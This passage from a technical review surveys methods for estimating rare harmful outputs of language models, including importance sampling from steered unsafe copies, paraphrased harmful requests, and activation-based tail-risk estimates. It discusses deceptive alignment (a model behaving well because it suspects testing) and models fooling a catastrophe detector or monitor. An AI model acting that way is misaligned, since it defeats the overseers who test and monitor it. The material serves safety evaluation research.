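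The training also needs risk scores for simulated deployments at full scale, which forecasting is supposed to make unnecessary. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore expect the training to be most useful to a developer who will make many later forecasts from small test sets. Repeated stress scenarios would involve many such forecasts, but fine-tuning changes the model, so the developer would have to repeat any earlier safety test that the change could have affected.

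## Sampling from an unsafe copy of the model

Any forecast from a test set depends on the query risks of its requests, and measuring those risks by direct Monte Carlo can take thousands of answers per request. Angell and colleagues need fewer because they sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, called the proposal model, which often produces harmful answers. They then reweight those answers to correct for the difference between the proposal model and the real model, called the target model. This method is importance sampling, which Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, traces back to nuclear-shielding calculations in 1950.

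The earlier repeated-sampling experiment took 3.13 million answers per model to reveal a difference in safety that one answer per request had missed. Across all five models, the share of the 313 requests answered harmfully ranged from 0.3% to 16.6% with one answer per request, and from 17.9% to 99.5% at least once in 10,000 samples. Phi-4 looked much like Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B in the one-answer test, where it answered 1.0% of requests harmfully. Its share rose to 27.1% with repeated sampling, which showed it to be far safer than either.

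### Weighting the answers

Keep the earlier notation, with $p$ for the target model and $h$ for the judge's verdict, and write $q(x \mid c)$ for the probability that the proposal model gives answer $x$ to request $c$. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ leaves the query risk unchanged:

$$Q(c) = \sum_x p(x \mid c)\,h(x;c) = \sum_x q(x \mid c)\,\frac{p(x \mid c)}{q(x \mid c)}\,h(x;c)$$

The second sum is an average over answers from the proposal model, so an analyst can estimate it by drawing $N$ answers from that model, giving each harmful one the weight $w = p/q$, adding up the weights and dividing by $N$. An answer that is twice as likely under the proposal model as under the target model gets a weight of one half. The estimator is unbiased as long as the proposal model can produce every harmful answer that the target model can.

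Language models suit this method because they assign an exact probability to any given answer. But nobody can compute the total probability of all harmful answers, because there are far too many to list.

Suppose there are only two possible outcomes, one harmful answer and one harmless one. The target model gives the harmful answer with probability $p = 10^{-6}$, and the proposal model gives it with probability $q = 0.5$. Each harmful answer then has a weight of $2 \times 10^{-6}$. A hundred samples contain about 50 harmful answers, so the estimate is about $50 \times 2 \times 10^{-6} / 100$, which is the correct value of $10^{-6}$. The relative standard error is

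$$\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{qN}}$$

which is the formula for direct Monte Carlo with $q$ in place of $p$. It comes to 10% with 100 samples, whereas direct Monte Carlo would need 100 million. But if the proposal model gave the harmful answer only once in 100 million times, the same precision would take 10 billion samples, a hundred times as many as direct sampling.

### When the proposal model misses a kind of harm

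Real harmful answers can be worded in many ways, and a proposal model can produce some of them often and others almost never. Suppose the target model has two kinds of harmful answer, A and B, each with a probability of $5 \times 10^{-7}$. The proposal model produces A half the time but B only once in a billion answers. An answer of kind A then has a weight of $10^{-6}$, and one of kind B a weight of 500.

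In a run of 1,000 samples, the analyst will almost certainly see about 500 answers of kind A and none of kind B. The estimate will be about $5 \times 10^{-7}$, with an apparent error of 3%, but the true risk is twice as high. About one run in a million will include a B, and the estimate from that run will be about 0.5. The average over all runs is still correct, but the variance per sample is 250 times that of direct Monte Carlo.

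Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, describes a milder case. He wanted to estimate the probability that a simulated software project with ten tasks would take more than 70 days. He first drew every task's duration from a distribution with four times the usual mean. One of the 10,000 samples carried 43% of the total weight, and the effective sample size was about five. He then lengthened only the four tasks on the critical path, where a delay holds up the whole project. This cut the variance of the estimate to about 1/1,200 of the variance under direct Monte Carlo.

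The number of samples needed depends on how far the proposal model is from an ideal one. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that under fairly general conditions this number is roughly $e^{D}$. For a rare event, $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between the target model restricted to its harmful answers and the proposal model. With direct sampling, $D$ equals $\ln(1/p)$, so the rule correctly gives $1/p$ samples. They also warn against using the sample variance to decide whether an estimate has converged. Doing so would have been misleading in the run that missed B, where the apparent error was 3%.

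*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for the estimate to converge on the true risk. The weight of a harmful answer drawn from the target model, divided by the number of samples, must be small compared with the true risk. The example fails this condition because half of the target model's harmful answers are of kind B, and a single B in 1,000 samples would add 0.5 to an estimate that should be one in a million.

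### Steering, mixing and switching

Angell and colleagues make their proposal models by activation steering. A model computes long lists of internal numbers, called activations, as it reads and writes. Researchers can average the activations over each of two contrasting sets of examples and take the difference as a direction associated with a behaviour, such as refusing. Shifting the activations along that direction, or removing part of them, makes the behaviour more or less frequent. This requires no retraining, and one number sets the strength of the shift.

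Stronger steering produces more harmful answers, but they resemble the target model's own harmful answers less. An answer's weight is a product with one factor per token, so small mismatches compound over its length. If each of 200 tokens were 5% more likely under the target model than under the proposal model, the answer's weight would be about 17,000. Angell and colleagues use two adjustments to bring the proposal model closer to the target.

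With mixing, each token comes from a blend of the two models, in which the target model has a share $\alpha$. The blend gives every token at least $\alpha$ times its probability under the target model, so no token can multiply the weight by more than $1/\alpha$. Hesterberg's original version, the defensive mixture, chooses between the two distributions once per sample. Applied to a language model, it would draw a share $\alpha$ of whole answers from the target model, and the weight of an entire answer could not exceed $1/\alpha$. Angell and colleagues mix at each token, so the per-token limits multiply. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the weight of a 100-token answer could in principle reach $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. Mixing token by token should still make large weights less common, but it gives no useful upper bound on the weight of a full answer.

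A guarantee for full answers could reduce the variance and still leave nearly every estimate too low. If a tenth of the answers in the A-and-B example came from the target model, the largest weight would fall from 500 to about 10, and the variance would fall from 250 times that of direct Monte Carlo to about 5 times. But only about one in 20,000 runs of 1,000 samples would contain a B, so nearly every estimate would still be half the true value.

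Switching uses the unsafe model for the first part of an answer and the target model for the rest. Each token after the switch has the same probability under both procedures, so it contributes a factor of 1 to the weight. If the switch came after 20 tokens, the 5% mismatch per token would produce a weight of about 2.7 rather than 17,000. Switching presumably works because a model's opening words often determine whether it will refuse. If the target model tends to return to a refusal later in the answer, an early switch will yield fewer harmful answers.

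### Choosing the settings

The ideal proposal model would produce only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the target model. Every weight would then equal the query risk, and a single sample would be enough. Nobody can sample from this ideal model directly, so Angell and colleagues look for the combination of steering strength, mixing share and switching point that comes closest to it in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

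They use the cross-entropy method. First they generate pilot answers under randomly chosen settings, and the judge marks the harmful ones. They then score each candidate setting $\phi$ by

$$L(\phi) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} w(x_i)\,h(x_i)\,\log q_\phi(x_i)$$

and pick the one with the lowest score. Here $k$ is the number of pilot answers, and $w$ corrects for the random settings that produced them. The score favours settings that make the target model's likelier harmful answers probable. Scoring a new setting requires one pass over each stored answer and no new writing, so a search over many settings is affordable.

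For the harmful requests, Angell and colleagues ran this search on 10% of the benchmark, then applied the single selected setting to all 313 requests. For every target model, this setting's 500-sample estimates were closer to the reference than those from the other steering strengths they tried.

The search can use only the harmful answers that appear in the pilot. Owen illustrates the problem by estimating the probability that the larger of two normally distributed numbers exceeds 6. Either number can exceed 6, so the event has two equally likely regions. The cross-entropy method moved towards one region and underestimated the probability by about half, much like the run that missed B. A steered language model could fail in the same way if, for instance, it complied openly but the target model's rare failures took the form of fiction.

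### How much sampling the method saved

For each request, Angell and colleagues compared an estimate from 1,000 samples of the proposal model with a reference estimate from 10,000 direct samples. Most of the estimates were close to the reference. The researchers estimate that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and say that 500 samples can estimate a probability of around $10^{-4}$. Importance sampling with 500 samples also found more requests with a nonzero risk than direct sampling did with 1,000.

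They then tested sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts), neither of which needs a harmful request. For each behaviour, they asked Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B a set of 20 leading questions, including one about the mating habits of an octopus that doesn't exist. A larger model judged the answers and counted only those that showed the behaviour and made sense. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer behaviour.

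That pattern fits the theory. When an event is common, direct sampling already finds enough examples, and Beh and colleagues suggest that it may converge faster when both methods work. The saving should therefore grow as events become rarer. If it stayed 20-fold, estimating a one-in-a-million risk every month for 20 deployment conditions, with a 10% error, would still take 1.2 billion answers a year instead of 24 billion.

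The sample count also leaves out the pilot answers and the extra pass in which the target model scores each answer. A developer who releases a new model version has to find a new steering direction and repeat the search. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) show in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that a proposal model tuned to one definition of harm may miss answers that count as harmful only under a wider one.

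### The same request in other words

Because these estimates took less compute, Angell and colleagues could measure the effect of rewording requests. They asked another model, Grok-3, for 25 paraphrases of each request, without telling it to make them more effective. Grok-3 refused to paraphrase four requests on biosecurity, which left 309 requests and 7,725 paraphrases.

One of the requests asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. The table gives the estimated risk for its original wording and for its riskiest paraphrase. The last two columns come from a separate check on 100 of the requests and show how many had at least one harmful answer in 100 direct samples per wording.

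| Model | Risk, original wording | Risk, riskiest paraphrase | Requests with a harmful answer, original | Requests with a harmful answer, riskiest paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | $9.3 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.19 | 5% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.28 | 11% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | $2.0 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.45 | 17% | 64% |

The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, so the direct check is valuable. It confirms that the riskiest paraphrases are much more dangerous than the originals, although it can't confirm the size of every shift.

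Some of the shift may come from paraphrases that changed the meaning. One original was a request for how to beat up a neighbour without leaving evidence, while its paraphrase was only about how to confront him physically and avoid detection. A model might reasonably treat the second request as milder. But the xenophobia paraphrases are very close to the original, and the estimated risk for Phi-4 still rose by a factor of about 200,000.

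In deployment, the average risk over the wordings users choose matters more than the risk of any one wording. Even if the other 24 paraphrases of the xenophobia request had no risk, the average for Phi-4 would be 0.19/25, or 0.76%, about 8,000 times the estimate for the original wording. A benchmark with one wording per request can therefore be wrong by a much larger factor than sampling error would cause in a well-run test.

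### Forecasting unseen wordings

Angell and colleagues also used the paraphrases to forecast worst-query risk. They split the 7,725 paraphrases at random, with 30% for evaluation and 70% to stand for a deployment. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of evaluation requests with a query risk of at most $\tau$, the forecast probability that at least one of $n$ new requests exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

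For example, if 1% of the evaluation requests exceed the threshold, 100 new requests have a 63% chance of including at least one that does. The forecasts matched the deployment set well at a range of thresholds.

Unlike the extreme value method of Jones and colleagues, this formula doesn't extrapolate. If no evaluation request exceeds the threshold, the forecast is zero for a deployment of any size.

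The agreement is also weaker evidence than the word "unseen" suggests, because paraphrases of the same request could fall on both sides of the split. If each paraphrase was assigned independently, the chance that none of a request's 25 paraphrases landed in the evaluation set was only about one in 7,500, so almost certainly all 309 requests were represented there. The test shows that the forecast carries over to new wordings of familiar requests. Keeping all 25 paraphrases of each request on the same side of the split would have shown whether it also carries over to new requests.

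### What 10,000 reference samples can confirm

The reference is far too small to check the smallest estimates. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Angell and colleagues estimate Phi-4's risk at $5.0 \times 10^{-12}$. At that rate, we would expect one harmful answer in about 200 billion direct samples, and the reference has 10,000.

The comparison excludes requests with a reference of zero. Judging by the repeated-sampling results, this would remove about 82% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B and 73% for Phi-4, but fewer than 1% for Llama-3.2-1B. The comparison therefore has the fewest checks for the models that fail most rarely, where a shortcut would be most useful.

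Leaving out the zeros also distorts the comparison for the requests that remain. A request with a true risk of $3 \times 10^{-5}$ has about a 26% chance of producing a harmful answer in 10,000 samples. If it does, the reference is at least $10^{-4}$, more than three times too high, and an accurate estimate would look too low. The comparison also raises all estimates below $10^{-6}$ to that value, which makes estimates that are far too small look less wrong than they are.

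Angell and colleagues acknowledge that the reference is less reliable for rare events. For example, for a reference of $10^{-3}$, they print a 95% confidence interval from $4.8 \times 10^{-4}$ to $1.8 \times 10^{-4}$. The upper end is a misprint and should be about $1.8 \times 10^{-3}$, so even at this rate the upper end is almost four times the lower end.

If an estimate is unbiased and can't be negative, Markov's inequality gives it at most a 10% chance of being ten or more times the true value, however poor the proposal model. There is no similar limit on how far it can fall below the true value, and a proposal model that misses a kind of harm will usually give an estimate that is too low. A high estimate is therefore good evidence that the judge would flag answers at a substantial rate, but an estimate of $5 \times 10^{-12}$ is weak evidence of safety. For the same request, Angell and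 colleagues report a risk of exactly zero for Qwen2.5-7B, but a risk of 14% for one paraphrase of the request.

*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, by Pernice and Aranguri, tests a simpler form of the method against a larger reference of 100,000 answers per request from Qwen 3 4B. The paper's main method is different. It blends the model with a version that has lost its tendency to refuse, measures how often the blends comply with harmful requests, and extends the trend to the original model. Among requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100, this separated those it answered at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it never answered. Blending matched direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer answers and beat importance sampling. But the importance sampling used the unsafe version as it was, without mixing, switching or a search for good settings, so the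 result doesn't show how the full method of Angell and colleagues would have done. Pernice and Aranguri also scored the methods on how well they separated the two groups, and a method can do this well even when its probabilities are wrong.

### Access, judges and longer outputs

Steering requires access to a model's weights, the learned numbers that define it. Developers have this access to their own models, but an outside tester who can only send requests to a closed model doesn't. Angell and colleagues suggest looking for proposal models that need only next-token probabilities and the ability to write the start of the model's answer. Many providers don't offer outsiders either.

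They also list the judge's mistakes as a source of error. Reweighting makes false alarms especially disruptive. In the two-outcome example, the target model almost always gives the harmless answer and the proposal model gives it half the time, so its weight is about 2. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer among 1,000 samples, the mistake adds 0.002 to the estimate, which is 2,000 times the true risk. An analyst can catch this by re-reading the flagged answers with the largest weights. There should be few of them.

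All the experiments used single requests to models that don't write out their reasoning first. For a reasoning model, Angell and colleagues propose that the weight cover both the reasoning and the answer, even if the judge reads only the answer. This keeps the formula correct but could require far more samples. If each token added 0.01 to the divergence $D$, Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule would require about 7 samples for 200 tokens and nearly 500 million for 2,000. A proposal model for long reasoning would have to differ from the target in only a few places, perhaps through a well-chosen switching point, and nobody has yet shown that this is possible.

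For conversations, they propose simulating the user and weighting each conversation by the product of the factors from the model's turns. The user's turns cancel out of the weight because the same simulator writes them whichever model is answering. If the simulator gives up after one refusal while real users rephrase and try again, the method will accurately estimate the risk for simulated users but not for real ones.

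## Estimating from a model's internal activations

Importance sampling needs a proposal model that sometimes produces the harm in question. The Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical research on AI alignment, is concerned with harms that no proposal model or tester has produced, because the inputs that trigger them are too rare to appear in any test. The center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the example of an AI engineering assistant that must never propose something like a doomsday device. Developers can look for inputs that lead to such proposals and train the model not to make them, but users and attackers will try inputs that the developers did not.

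A model could also behave well in training only because it suspects it is in training, which researchers call deceptive alignment. The Alignment Research Center argues that even a skilled deceiver would occasionally confuse tests with real use. Across a broad range of inputs, it would then be more likely than an honest model to behave catastrophically, though the probability might still be too low to show up in billions of samples. Researchers could use even a rough estimate of that probability to tell the two models apart.

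The Center hopes to get such estimates from a model's activations. In its example, an action counts as catastrophic only if it is extreme in 20 respects at once, and the internal feature behind each is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability is $(1/100)^{20}$, or $10^{-40}$, and the analyst can calculate it without finding a catastrophic input. But if a common factor always switched on all 20 features together, the probability would be one in 100, so the estimate depends almost entirely on how the analyst assumes the features combine.

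### A task with a known answer

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, turned this concern into a task that they could check. They estimate

$$P_{x \sim D}\,[\,M(x) = t\,]$$

where $D$ is a distribution of random inputs, $M(x)$ is the next token to which the model gives the highest score, or logit, and $t$ is a chosen target token. Unlike with query risk, all the randomness comes from the input, because the model always picks its top token.

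The researchers used three small transformers (the standard design for language models) with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as hexadecimal strings and sequences of Spanish words. To calculate reference probabilities, they ran each model on $2^{32}$ inputs of each kind, about 4.3 billion. They then chose up to 256 target tokens per kind with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, and allowed each method about 65,000 model runs per estimate. With that many runs, direct Monte Carlo would find the most common of these tokens 0.7 times on average and the rarest 0.00007 times.

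Two of their methods search over inputs. One raises the probability of each input token that tends to push up the target's logit. The other takes a random walk through the inputs, changing one token at a time. Both then reweight the inputs they sample, as importance sampling does, and return zero if none of them triggers the target.

Some triggers are practically impossible to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a code designed so that nobody can work out the input from it. No search would find an input with a given hash, but one can easily estimate the probability of that hash, about $10^{-77}$, by treating the output as random.

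### Recombining activations

Wu and Hilton's quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) starts from the activation just before the model scores the possible next tokens, and it doesn't require finding a trigger. In these models, the activation is a list of 512 numbers. An analyst records it for $n$ random inputs and rescales the results so that different directions are uncorrelated. The analyst then finds the direction in which the smallest departure from the average would give the target token the highest score, and splits each activation into a part $a$ along that direction and a remainder $b$.

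The analyst combines every $a$ with every $b$ and reports the share of the $n^2$ combinations in which the target wins. With 65,536 inputs, there are 4.3 billion combinations, as many as there are inputs in the reference. By sorting the values of $a$, the analyst can count the winning combinations without checking each one.

For instance, suppose the target wins when $a + b$ exceeds 8, and three inputs give the pairs (5, 1), (1, 4) and (2, 2). None of the three sums exceeds 8, so direct sampling returns zero. QLD returns one in nine, because one of the nine ways of pairing an $a$ with a $b$ exceeds 8 (5 + 4). This approach is right if a large $a$ is as likely to occur with a large $b$ as with a small one, but if the two never occur together, the true probability is zero.

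The number of inputs QLD needs depends on how evenly $a$ and $b$ contribute. Direct sampling needs about 100 million inputs to find an event with a probability of $10^{-8}$. If $a$ and $b$ are normally distributed, QLD needs about 10,000 when they contribute equally, about 28,000 when one has twice the weight of the other, and still 100 million when only one contributes.

More samples can't correct a false assumption of independence. When Wu and Hilton ran QLD with many more samples, its accuracy improved but levelled off below that of the search methods. Rescaling removes correlation, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other, particularly at their extremes.

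### Reaching a rare event in stages

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu replace the recombination step with adaptive multilevel splitting, a method that physicists use to simulate rare events. It breaks one small probability into a product of larger ones:

$$P(s \ge 0) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1})$$

The score $s$ is the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so the target becomes the top token when $s$ reaches zero. The levels $L_k$ rise in steps from minus infinity to zero. If each of seven levels keeps 10% of the population, the estimated probability is $0.1^7$, or $10^{-7}$. With a population of 2,000, about 200 would survive each level, enough to estimate the fraction kept at each level reasonably well.

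Parulekar and Liu start with 2,000 recorded activations and set each threshold so that the top 40% pass, which means that a probability of $10^{-7}$ takes about 18 levels. They discard the activations that fail and copy the survivors until there are 2,000 again. The copies then have to move apart, or the population would soon consist of duplicates of a few ancestors. Each one makes 900 small moves of the form

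$$u' = u + h\,\nabla \log \pi(u) + \sqrt{2h}\;\xi$$

where $u$ is the rescaled activation, $h$ the step size, $\xi$ random noise and $\pi$ a fitted prior, meaning a formula for how common each activation is. The gradient $\nabla \log \pi$ points towards more typical activations, not towards the target token. The method rejects any move that would take an activation back below the current threshold, so the population gets closer to the rare event only because the threshold rises.

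The true distribution of a model's activations has no known formula, so the method needs a prior. Parulekar and Liu treat the 512 rescaled coordinates as independent and give each a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution. Even a perfect run therefore estimates the probability under this prior, not under real inputs. Some of the activations it reaches may not correspond to any possible text.

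The choice of tail for the prior greatly affects the estimates for some inputs. In a check on 12 target tokens with hexadecimal inputs and the two-layer model, a normal prior gave estimates at least 1,000 times too low for 11 of the tokens. The prior that Parulekar and Liu chose did so for one token, and a prior with still heavier tails did so for none. The choice made little difference for Python code and English words. A user who didn't know the true probabilities couldn't tell whether the choice mattered for their inputs.

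### What a zero estimate should cost

Comparing these methods requires a penalty for each error, and squared error is useless at this scale. If the true probability is $10^{-9}$, an estimate of $10^{-6}$ is a thousand times too high but has a squared error of only about $10^{-12}$. Wu and Hilton therefore used a loss that depends on the ratio of the true probability $p$ to the estimate $\hat p$, known as the Itakura–Saito loss:

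$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1$$

It is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. But it is infinite when $\hat p$ is zero, and several of the methods often returned zero.

Wu and Hilton solved this by transforming every estimate $x$ into $ax^c + b$ before scoring it, with $a$, $b$ and $c$ chosen to minimise the loss. The constant $b$ raises estimates of zero above zero. They left out each token in turn when fitting, so no token's own probability helped to correct its estimate, but they still needed the true probabilities of the other tokens. Someone estimating an unknown risk doesn't have those and couldn't make this correction. The results show each method's loss after the correction, averaged over the eight kinds of input, so lower is better.

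| Layers | Best constant guess | QLD | Token-by-token search | Random-walk search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.49 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 2.59 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 2.62 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

Estimates that are about 11 times too high on every token, or about 3.8 times too low, would give a loss of 1.48. The best constant guess for the four-layer model has the same loss as estimates that are 36 times too high or 5.3 times too low. The search methods clearly add information, but QLD adds less as the models get deeper.

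Parulekar and Liu avoid the correction by changing the loss. Their shifted-power loss is

$$p^{\alpha-2}\int_{p}^{\hat p} (t-p)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt$$

The tiny shift $\varepsilon$ keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent $\alpha$ sets the relative penalty for underestimates and overestimates. The two penalties are about equal at $\alpha = 1.5$, and at $\alpha = 2$ the formula is the Itakura–Saito loss apart from the shift. The factor in front makes the penalty for a tenfold error about the same at $10^{-5}$ as at $10^{-9}$. The penalties below follow from the formula, with the shift left out of the first four rows.

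| Estimate | Penalty at α = 1.5 | Penalty at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 times too low | 59 | 992 |
| Zero, when the truth is $10^{-7}$ | about 330 | about 300,000 |

The last row depends mainly on the choice of $\varepsilon$, so the score of a method that often returns zero partly reflects that choice. The comparison between QLD and splitting is much less sensitive to it. Their ranking hardly changed when Parulekar and Liu varied $\varepsilon$ over four orders of magnitude.

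### Why the ranking reverses

With the new loss and no correction, the average losses were as follows.

| Layers | α | Token-by-token search | Random-walk search | QLD | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 225 | 456 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 443 | 453 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 707 | 380 | 47 | 28 |
| 1 | 2 | 83,800 | 312,000 | 7.9 | 670 |
| 2 | 2 | 338,000 | 285,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 | 2 | 538,000 | 279,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

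The search methods, which did best in Wu and Hilton's comparison, come last here because of their zeros. Splitting has the lowest loss when both kinds of error cost the same, although on the two-layer model it is nearly level with QLD, entirely because of hexadecimal inputs. When underestimates cost more, QLD has the lowest loss on all three models. (Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the public code for QLD, which improved its results.)

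QLD does well at $\alpha = 2$ because it tends to overestimate. On the one-layer model's rarest targets, with probabilities of roughly one to five in a billion, its loss at $\alpha = 1.5$ was 139, the same as if every estimate were about 5,000 times too high. At $\alpha = 2$, an error of that size gives a loss of only about 7.5. Someone checking for a catastrophic failure might accept many such false alarms, but the estimates would be of little use for deciding which of 50 possible failures to fix first.

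Parulekar and Liu didn't include a constant guess in their comparison, and it would have done well. If the true probabilities are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, as they roughly are, answering "one in 10 million" for every token gives an average loss of about 5 at $\alpha = 1.5$, lower than any method's average on any of the three models. At $\alpha = 2$, the best constants in Wu and Hilton's experiment scored about 2.5, again lower than every method here. The guess has an unfair advantage because it relies on all the targets lying between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, which an analyst facing a new failure wouldn't know. A few very large errors can also dominate these averages. Still, I wouldn't rely on an uncorrected estimate from either method for a loss calculation.

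Repeating the estimate wouldn't expose the errors, because they are specific to the token and prior. Parulekar and Liu ran both methods five times on each of 264 targets, and differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance in the error. For splitting, the tokens' average errors had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 3.1 orders of magnitude, depending on the setting.

The reference is also noisy for the rarest targets, with a relative error of 48% at $10^{-9}$. That error is small compared with the methods' own errors, but when Parulekar and Liu removed the targets with the fewest events, splitting no longer beat QLD consistently at $\alpha = 1.5$. Splitting's advantage is in the rare events. For the most common targets, QLD had a lower loss than splitting on both the two-layer model (15 against 89) and the four-layer model (10 against 31).

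#### The computing bill

For each target, splitting took 300 to 400 times as long as QLD and three to seven times as long as the search methods. On the two-layer model, it also used roughly 40 to 120 times as much arithmetic as the search methods, so the comparison doesn't show which method works best with a fixed compute budget.

The reference calculation covers every token in the vocabulary at once, while splitting has to start again for each target token. For the two-layer model, splitting takes less than 1/500 as many arithmetic operations as the reference calculation for one target, but nearly half as many for 256. QLD reuses the same 65,536 recorded activations for every target, so estimating the risk for 20 deployment conditions every month would take about 16 million model runs a year, regardless of the number of targets.

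### Calculating without samples

More recent work at the Alignment Research Center estimates the average output of a simple network from its weights alone, without samples (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*). The first author is not the Wu of Wu and Hilton. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a stack of layers in which each unit adds up its weighted inputs and applies a fixed function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

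Cumulant propagation describes the activations at each layer by a few summary numbers, called cumulants, and calculates how the next layer changes them. The first cumulant is the mean, and the second is the variance, or the covariance between two units. The third and higher cumulants measure departures from a normal distribution.

The higher cumulants matter in the tail because they capture features such as skew. For example, if 100 independent standard normal inputs have their negative values replaced with zero and are each multiplied by 0.1, their sum has a mean of 3.99 and a variance of 0.34. A normal distribution with that mean and variance exceeds 6 with a probability of about 0.029%. The real sum is skewed to the right, and including the third cumulant roughly doubles the estimate, to 0.060%.

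Wu and colleagues prove that, for random weights, a fixed number of layers and suitable functions, their best algorithm can reach a given small error with less computation than sampling, by a factor equal to the network's width. In experiments on networks 256 units wide, its mean squared error was about 1,000 times lower than that of sampling with the same amount of arithmetic for two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times lower for four. For eight, it was less accurate than sampling when it tracked cumulants up to the fourth order.

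They also estimated the probability that an output unit's value exceeds a threshold. The method kept relative error below 30% for probabilities near $2 \times 10^{-6}$, using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples would take. Direct Monte Carlo would need around six million samples to match that accuracy. The method beat every alternative they tried for probabilities down to nearly $2 \times 10^{-8}$. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but other steps take up most of the current code's running time.

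The guarantee covers networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Training gives the weights the structure that makes a model useful or dangerous, and the method can't yet account for that structure well. Wu and colleagues propose treating trained weights as part structure and part randomness, and they expect to need a record of the training to separate the two. Cumulant propagation shows that sampling isn't always the most compute-efficient way to estimate a rare event, but it can't yet be applied to a language model.

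### Whether a monitor would be enough

A developer could instead have a weaker, trusted model check each action before it takes effect. The Center's approach already assumes a catastrophe detector, a program that recognises catastrophic actions. If that detector is just one pass through a weaker model, running it during deployment would handle most of the same cases without anyone having to estimate a probability of $10^{-9}$.

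The Alignment Research Center assumes that checking every output would take too many resources. That seems doubtful for a small detector, but plausible for one that has to run experiments or examine a long plan in detail. A stronger reply is that blocking an action helps only if there is something safe to do instead. An agent halfway through repairing a power grid may not be able to stop safely. Developers could also train a model to lower its estimated probability of catastrophe, whereas a monitor doesn't make the model less likely to try to cause one.

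Monitoring and estimation both fail if the model can reliably fool the detector. A detector that recognised only one catastrophe in a million would be worthless as a monitor, but it could in principle still be used for estimation, because a dangerous model would have a higher probability of setting it off than a safe one. The estimator would then have to resolve probabilities a million times smaller, though, and existing estimators are already wrong by orders of magnitude at $10^{-9}$. I think the objection is right for the models that developers deploy today, because monitors exist and usable estimates of this kind don't.

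### From one token to harmful conduct

Wu and Hilton point out that a developer worried about a single token could filter it out. The failures that matter involve long answers or many actions. In principle, the same formula covers these failures if a judge model reads the whole output and the event is defined as the judge's verdict. The network to analyse would then include every step of generating the output, plus the judge, for a total of many thousands of layers in sequence. Cumulant propagation struggled with eight layers, and QLD did worse with four layers than with one.

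The inputs are also much simpler than real ones. Every experiment here drew each token independently, so even the English inputs were lists of unrelated words. Nobody can write down the distribution of real requests, although a second language model could generate similar ones. Parulekar and Liu say they haven't tested whether their prior would suit the activations of a large modern model. Outside testers who can only send requests can't use QLD or splitting, just as they can't use steering.

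A large developer could check estimates for single-token events even on a frontier model, since a reference of 4.3 billion inputs at 30 tokens each comes to about 130 billion tokens. No such reference is possible for agents whose runs last ten hours or more. An activation-based estimate of the probability that an agent attacks a real system would have to rest on an untested prior for the agent's most extreme activations. On the two-layer model, changing only the prior's tail made most of the estimates for hexadecimal inputs 1,000 times too low.

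## Fleets of agents that fail together

A company that runs a thousand agents needs to know both how often each one fails and how many could fail at once. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of failing on a given day, so ten fail on average. If they fail independently, the 99.5th percentile is 19 failures, meaning that fewer than one day in 200 has more than 19.

Now suppose a common factor, such as a faulty model update, occurs on 1% of days. On those days each agent has a 50.5% chance of failing, and on other days a 0.5% chance. The average is still ten failures a day, since 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 505 = 10, but the 99.5th percentile is about 505.

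| Failures per day among 1,000 agents | Independent | With common factor |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 3.1 | 50 |
| 98th percentile | 17 | 11 |
| 99.5th percentile | 19 | about 505 |
| Average of the worst 0.5% of days | 20 | about 518 |

At the 98th percentile, the fleet with the common factor looks safer than the fleet without it. On the 99 days out of 100 when the factor is absent, it averages only five failures, and an operator who watches it for 100 days has a 37% chance of never seeing the factor. Running a thousand agents for a day gives a thousand observations of individual failure but only one of the common factor, so estimating the factor's frequency with a 10% error would take about 10,000 days, or 27 years.

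In this example, the correlation $\rho$ between the failures of any two agents is 0.25. If $K$ of $n$ agents fail and each has a failure probability of $p$, the variance of the share that fails is

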